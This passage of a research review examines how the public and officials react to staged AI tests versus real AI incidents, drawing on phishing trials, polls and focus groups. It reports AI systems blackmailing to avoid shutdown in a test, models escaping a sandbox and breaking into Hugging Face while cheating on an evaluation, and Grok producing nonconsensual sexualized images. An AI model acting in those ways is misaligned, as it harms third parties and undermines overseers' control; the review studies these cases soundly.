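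More immersive tools have had better results. In *Virtual reality reduces COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy in the wild*, Vandeweerdt, Luong and colleagues (2022) report that virtual reality reduced hesitancy in a randomized trial. *Interactive, Narrative-Based Digital Health Interventions for Vaccine Communication* reviews 12 studies that measured intentions to vaccinate, most of which found an improvement. But the tools in that review also tell stories, so their success can't be attributed to interaction alone.

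### Fake attacks from an employer

Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to get people to click on a harmful link or give away a password. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations, and anyone who clicks lands on a page explaining the mistake. Unlike a patient watching an animation, an employee who gets one of these emails doesn't know that it is a lesson, which makes these tests the closest everyday case of a staged attack on the learner.

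In 2023, the hospital system UC San Diego Health tested this practice on 19,789 employees over eight monthly rounds (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*). It randomly assigned them to five groups. Four groups saw different kinds of training page when they clicked. The fifth saw only an error message, which did not tell them they had fallen for a test.

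Employees in the training groups had an average click rate on the later emails that was 1.7 percentage points lower. This difference was statistically significant but much smaller than the differences between emails. About 2 percent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 31 percent clicked on one about a change in vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56 percent of all employees clicked at least once.

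The average understates the training's effect on people who saw it, because employees who never clicked never got any training. If a third of the employees in the training groups had seen a training page by a typical point in the study, and only they benefited, a drop of 1.7 points across everyone would mean a drop of about 5 points among that third. Even so, many of them would still have clicked on a convincing email.

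Over half of the training sessions also ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of all sessions. Employees who completed an interactive lesson later had 19 percent lower odds of clicking than those who received one but didn't finish it. But they chose to finish, so they may have been more careful to begin with.

An earlier trial, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), found that training made things worse. Half of the participants who fell for a test went to a voluntary training page and the other half didn't. The half with training later clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the half without. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, 2024) found that training helped, but attributed the benefit to the periodic reminder that phishing exists, since few employees read the lesson. Ho and colleagues add that in Lain's later study, trained employees did no better than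 those who got only an email warning of consequences if they failed future tests. A written warning may therefore do as much as the lesson that follows a staged attack.

Some employees may even learn that clicking is safe. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 rounds of tests on 19,341 university employees. People who had clicked on one test email clicked on the next 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for people who hadn't. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between employees, but the researchers estimate that clicking itself raised the chance of clicking again by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They suggest that a mistake without consequences can embolden people, much as a near miss can when people see it as a disaster that did not occur. Pages that appealed to emotion or clearly told people how to report an email largely removed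 the effect.

This study had no random assignment, and everyone who clicked also saw a training page, so it can't separate the effect of clicking from the effect of the page. The hospital trial is better evidence on whether training helps. Neither study could show what these employees would have learned from an actual loss, because they never lost anything by clicking.

### A faithful simulation of a rare harm is mostly uneventful

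Simulated phishing can be fairly realistic, because real phishing emails are common. Rare harms are much harder to simulate realistically. If a harm happens on 1 occasion in 1,000, about nine out of ten people would finish 100 draws at that rate without seeing it, and many would probably feel reassured. At the invented rate of one blackmail attempt in twelve million office tasks, a person would need about 36 million draws for a 95 percent chance of seeing one, which would take more than a year of clicking once a second, day and night.

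A demonstration in which the harm always happens has the opposite problem, because it shows people clearly what the event is like but misleads them about how often it happens. A designer could compromise by showing a 1-in-1,000 harm in one draw out of 20, but this exaggerates the risk 50-fold. She could tell people about the exaggeration, but they might not correct for it, as readers of the welfare story didn't.

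The vaccine simulation avoided this problem by showing outcomes for 100,000 vaccinated and 100,000 unvaccinated people, enough for even a rare side effect to appear at its true rate. But at that scale viewers watch totals change instead of experiencing cases one at a time, which makes the simulation more like a moving chart. The investors who saw a past crash only on a graph behaved almost the same as those who didn't see it.

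### Letting people watch or run an AI test

None of the trials above involved an AI system, so applying them to demonstrations of AI misbehavior is partly guesswork. Much depends on what the audience does. A legislator who watches a researcher run the blackmail scenario once sees one outcome, probably one the researcher knew was likely. He learns little about how often the model makes such threats that he couldn't have read in a report, though seeing the model write the threat may make it harder to dismiss as a story.

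He would learn more by running the test himself. If the model blackmails in 84 percent of runs, he would have about an 83 percent chance of seeing it decline at least once in ten runs. He could then change one detail of the scenario at a time and see whether the threats stopped. His experience would be a reliable guide to how the model behaves in the test, but not to how often such situations arise in real offices.

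The demonstrator should also know which AI model he is using. Anthropic's newer models never blackmail anyone in the original scenario, so showing blackmail requires an older model or a different setup. If the audience thinks the older model is a current one, they will be misinformed, even if every run was genuine.

A demonstration can also target the viewer. A security team could clone a colleague's voice, call the bookkeeper to ask for a payment, and reveal the trick before any money moved. The reveal matters because a bookkeeper who never learned that the call was fake would have experienced an ordinary phone call. When an AI argued for wrong answers in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people became much harder to persuade only if they learned the correct answer after each conversation.

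The phishing trials suggest that such a trick would make people only slightly more careful in later calls. But those trials measured vigilance, which employees have to keep up with every email for months. Removing an assistant's access to the company inbox or voting for a law that requires testing takes only one decision. A demonstration whose effect fades within a week could still influence either decision if people make it before then.

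Researchers could record a set of runs and randomly assign people to read a summary of them, watch them or step through them one by one. Everyone would get the same evidence, so any difference in their reactions would come from how they received it. The researchers would ask participants how likely they think the behavior is in ordinary use, how worried they are and which laws they support. A month later, the researchers would check what access participants had given their own assistants. Some participants should get a set of runs in which the model behaves well. If simulated experience helps people learn, those participants should become less worried. If they also become more worried, they are probably reacting to the drama of the demonstration.

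## How have people reacted to AI tests and to real AI incidents?

Studies of gambles, floods and phishing emails offer only indirect evidence of how people will react to news about AI. Several research teams have asked people about AI directly, but most of them tested warnings about what AI might do, not reports of what it had done.

### Headlines about catastrophe

Some critics worry that talk of human extinction distracts people from problems AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 9,300 people in the US and 1,500 in the UK. Participants were recruited in 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

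Some participants read five headlines, with a few opening lines each, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Those increases are 6 to 7 percent of the scale's range. On a 10-point scale, the third experiment found a rise of 0.31 points, or about 3 percent of the range, which was not statistically significant after an adjustment for the number of hypotheses. The adjustment matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses, and three or four would probably pass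 the usual test by chance even if all of them were false.

The headlines did not consistently make people less concerned about present harms. Participants thought these harms were more likely than catastrophes, whatever they had read. In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale, but there was no such drop in the third.

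Hoes and Gilardi compared alarming headlines with no headlines, so the effect they found includes any influence of simply reading about AI. Ward and Noetel's story experiment found a much smaller difference, but it compared two alarming texts. The capability question was also ambiguous, as the researchers noticed. It asked how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" each problem, so participants could give a higher rating because they now thought a catastrophe was possible, even if they didn't expect one. Likewise, people who read about the blackmail test can think AI is capable of blackmail without expecting it to happen.

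### Messages meant to mobilize people

Making a catastrophe seem more possible doesn't necessarily make people do anything about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, and their stated aim is to get the public to demand action on AI.

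Possible explanations for why people care more about job losses than extinction are that they avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The message test can't show which of these explanations is right. People also think job losses are more likely, which may be reason enough to care more about them.

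Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at online searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after prominent scientists and executives warned of it in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to AI chatbots, including that of teenager Adam Raine.

The blackmail test had been in the news that May and June, which allows a rough comparison between a staged test and real harm. Coverage of the test produced no visible rise in searches for "AI regulation", while coverage of the deaths did. But the deaths differ from the blackmail test in many ways besides being real. Parents can imagine losing a child, and the deaths involved a product that many teenagers use. People who read about the test may have searched for something else instead, such as the name of the model.

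### A lecture at Harvard

A longer argument can change people's views more, at least for an evening. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026 for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarized the argument of his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised counterarguments. About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match the two surveys for 89 of them.

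The survey asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

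This audience was far from typical. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent. The survey also had no comparison group, and people who have just heard an author make his case may feel some pressure to agree with him.

The event had the largest effect on people who knew little about the subject. Estimates rose by an average of 12 points among the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, and by 3 points among the 32 who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI experts became slightly more concerned after reading about AI safety, but the data were too weak to show that the readings had any effect. A report of a staged test may likewise have the most influence on people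 who have never thought about the subject.

### A test that became a real break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several of its models, with some of the usual safeguards reduced. It had tried to isolate the models from the internet, but they got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were mainly trying to cheat by finding the answers to the test, and no human had directed them to attack anyone.

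The models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained login details for the company's messaging platform and a limited amount of private data. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and a customer's application on Modal, another company's platform. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. An agent here is a running copy of a model that acts on its own. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) explains that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 but didn't know which model was behind it. OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21.

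The event began as a test and became a real incident when it reached a company uninvolved in the test. It helps in judging the objection that researchers had left the model in the blackmail test almost no acceptable way to succeed. OpenAI hadn't designed its own test to produce misbehavior, but it seems to have created similar pressure by accident. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI thinks the agents' refusal to give up on such tasks was a major cause of what they did.

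We can't tell even from a real incident how often models misbehave in ordinary use. In its technical report, quoted by CyberScoop, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions of the public version of ChatGPT.

Reactions to the Hugging Face break-in varied even among people who follow AI closely. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) pointed out that safety researchers had been predicting something like it for years. The Platformer column *A big week for AI denialism* argued that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the break-in implied.

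The people at Hugging Face experienced the attack firsthand. Their chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power to build defenses, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. But he was speaking for a company with a claim against OpenAI, so his demands are a poor guide to how the experience changed his view of AI.

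### The focus groups of July and August 2026

The most direct evidence that a real incident persuades people comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they listen to it. Engagious tested messages about AI risk on groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in two rounds, the first on July 28 and 29 and the second on August 13 and 20.

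The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in, and it reports that this account had "a sizable persuasive effect". Participants no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering, and many were horrified.

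Most of them had never heard of the break-in, although OpenAI had disclosed it three or four weeks earlier. They learned of it from a script, just as other people learned of the blackmail test from a newspaper. So the result suggests that a real event can be more persuasive than a warning, but it isn't evidence of how people react to living through one.

These results warrant caution because focus groups are small and Engagious didn't randomly assign people to hear one script or the other. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds. It replaced the argument that AI is making people dumber with the argument that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better, and added an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Either change could have made participants more receptive to the rest of the message.

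The biggest problem is that the break-in replaced an argument that conservatives may have rejected because they distrust technology executives. If so, almost any evidence from another source would have done better. The second script also told a story, while the first relied on the opinions of famous people.

Suppose a warning from executives persuades 30 percent of listeners and the true story of the break-in persuades 50 percent. If the same story persuaded 45 percent of listeners who thought it was a staged test, then 15 of the 20 extra points would come from having a concrete story and 5 from its being true. If it persuaded only 32 percent of those listeners, then 18 of the 20 points would come from its being true. The focus group results are consistent with either case.

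None of the experiments or focus groups described here presented the same AI misbehavior as staged to some people and as real to others, so their results don't show which of these possibilities is right. Ward and Noetel's most effective story described a hypothetical attack, which suggests that an event may not have to be real to alarm people.

The focus groups offer some evidence about familiar plots. After hearing about the break-in, participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. They seem to have taken the story as science fiction coming true, rather than dismissing it because it resembled films. Something that happened to an actual company is probably harder to dismiss as a familiar plot. The script's mention of Hollywood may also have helped, because participants heard the objection before they could raise it themselves.

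The story had less room to raise support for policy, because participants in the first round already supported six specific measures, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government tests of AI systems, mandatory reporting of worrying incidents and a "kill switch" for a crisis. People who find the worst dangers implausible may still favor rules against them, so a staged test that fails to convince someone of those dangers might not reduce their support for regulation.

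### An incident with real victims

The break-in at Hugging Face did limited damage, and the news featured no individual victim. Grok, the chatbot from Musk's xAI, did more obvious harm. In May 2026, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) included a question about sexualized pictures that Grok had made and posted. At least 1.8 million of the pictures showed women, many of whom had not consented, and over 23,000 showed children. The poll then asked people to say in their own words how they felt.

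People reacted more negatively to this incident than to anything else in the poll, and outrage and disgust were the most common response, at 34 percent. They had read a short description made up mostly of large numbers, with no name or photograph. This is some evidence that an account of real harm can provoke strong feelings without an identifiable victim. But sexualized images of children would disgust most people however they heard about them, and the poll included no staged version for comparison.

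Another 13 percent said they hadn't heard about the incident. Because they volunteered this in answer to a question about their feelings, the true share may well have been higher.

### Polls before and after July 21

Polls from before and after July 21 might show whether news of the Hugging Face break-in changed many minds, but they are comparable only if they use the same question. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 57 percent of likely voters would ban local data centers if the alternative was to allow them with no AI rules, and 38 percent would if the alternative was to allow them with safety rules. Changing the wording shifted support for a ban by 19 points within one survey.

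Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported in September that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. An October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC found that 64 percent of Americans thought so, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The 14-point difference doesn't establish that opinion changed, because one poll surveyed voters and the other all adults, and they may have asked the question differently.

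The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides the best baseline. It covers two surveys of about 1,300 American adults, and nearly all participants took both. The first survey ended on March 20 and the second on July 19, two days before OpenAI's disclosure.

| | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% |
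| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 42% | 39% |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 49% | 61% |

Only the change in opinions on data centers was statistically significant. It shows that opinions about AI can shift considerably in four months without a famous case of AI misbehavior, perhaps because people began hearing about plans for data centers near their homes. A third survey with the same questions would be a good test of whether the break-in affected opinions, especially if it included the same people.

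Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares answers from before and after the break-in. In October 2026, 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025. But much else happened in the ten months between the polls.

The rise may also have begun before July. Between Annenberg's two surveys, the share who thought the government had done too little rose by 2.5 points in about four months. If that was a trend and not chance, it would produce a rise of about six points over ten months even without the break-in. This is only a rough check because the questions differ, but it suggests that we can infer little about the effect of a single event from the six-point rise.

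Opinion of AI had been getting worse even earlier. In Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025), the share who thought programs like ChatGPT were good for America fell from 48 percent in July 2025 to 41 percent that December, and the share who thought them bad rose from 28 to 40 percent. In July, two months after the first reports of the blackmail test, people were still more positive about AI than in June 2023, when 35 percent thought it good for the country and 34 percent bad. The blackmail story may have had some effect, but it clearly didn't turn most people against AI.

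A real effect of the break-in might also not appear in polls because support on some questions was already too high to rise much. In June, 86 percent of the voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey already wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, and 84 percent wanted Congress to address the risk of losing control of AI.

The other reason is that many people probably never heard about it. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 percent of Americans did, and that it raised support for regulation among them by 5 percentage points. National support would then rise by

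0.30 × 5 = 1.5 percentage points

A pollster would need about 16,000 people in each of two separate polls to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change that small. Very few polls are that large, but YouGov surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 for Anthropic (2026), which plans to repeat the survey regularly. Respondents worried more about criminals, governments and terrorists misusing AI than about AI "going rogue".

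### People with experience of their own

Polls also allow a rough check on whether direct experience of AI makes people more or less concerned. In the second Annenberg survey, 54 percent of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. The gap was much smaller on regulation, where 71 percent of non-users and 63 percent of heavy users said the government had done too little.

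Anthropic found a similar pattern. People who used AI every day both at work and at home were less worried than the public about all 20 harms listed, but 74 percent of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71 percent of people overall. Long safe use seems to go with less worry but not much less support for rules, though this may be because people who worry less are more likely to use AI.

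Most heavy users haven't been harmed, so their answers reflect safe experience more than lived harm. The survey's results on dependence are a little closer to measuring experience of harm. In the survey, 56 percent of Americans worried that AI would leave people unable to think for themselves. About a fifth of those who worried would find it very disruptive to lose access to AI tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who didn't. The people most at risk of depending on AI were therefore less likely to have this worry.

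People who see the harm in others may react differently. In another Anthropic study, of 81,000 Claude users, educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average user to say they had seen people's thinking skills decline. In the national survey, educators were also among the occupational groups most worried about dependence. But educators might worry about this even without having seen it, because their job is to teach people to think.

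### How many people had heard of the blackmail test?

None of these polls measured how many people had heard of the blackmail test. The closest figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted about four months after the test became news. Just under half knew that AI systems can already deceive people, and fewer knew that these systems can act to avoid being shut down. Some who answered correctly may have been guessing, and others may have learned the answers from films or other experiments.

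People who scored well overall on questions about what AI can do were more concerned about losing control of it. Among high scorers, 77 percent thought the risk of uncontrollable AI was a good reason not to develop superhuman systems, compared with 52 percent of low scorers. High scorers also had more education and higher incomes, so their knowledge may not explain the difference.

*2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a September poll by Demand Progress, mentions blackmail directly. It found that 63 percent of respondents thought AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, "for instance" to develop weapons or to blackmail users. Someone who feared only the weapons would still have said yes. The question also asked about expectations, and a person can expect AI blackmail without having heard of any test.

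News coverage is a better guide to how the story spread than to how many people it reached. In June 2025, Anthropic wrote in *Agentic misalignment* that the blackmail result had received "widespread attention" and stressed that no real people had been involved or harmed.

The story returned in February 2026, when a video circulated on social media of Daisy McGregor, Anthropic's UK policy chief, describing the test at a conference in Sydney the year before. One widely followed account posted the clip as breaking news on February 11, claiming that Claude was willing to blackmail and kill to avoid being shut down. The account mentioned that this had happened in testing, but NDTV left that out of its headline, *Anthropic's AI model Claude threatened blackmail and murder under shutdown pressure*.

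Another round of coverage followed in May, after Anthropic explained why it thought the model had behaved this way. The opening of The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the company, the executive and his affair as fictional. Readers of different reports therefore had very different chances of learning that the event was staged. Anyone who asks the public about the blackmail test should also ask whether they think the threat was real, because people who believe a real engineer was threatened are reacting to what they think was a real incident.

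### Officials

Anthropic seems to have designed the test with officials in mind. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers". The results had to be "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about the risk before. These remarks explain the test's purpose but aren't evidence that any official changed their mind.

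CyberScoop reports that in August 2026, within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details, and Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena.

Attorneys general enforce the law, so a break-in at a real company gives them something to investigate. A test with an invented engineer gives them much less reason to demand documents, however alarming they find it. Their stronger response to real incidents therefore doesn't show that they take those incidents more seriously than staged tests. Researchers would have to ask officials directly to compare how the two events affected their beliefs.
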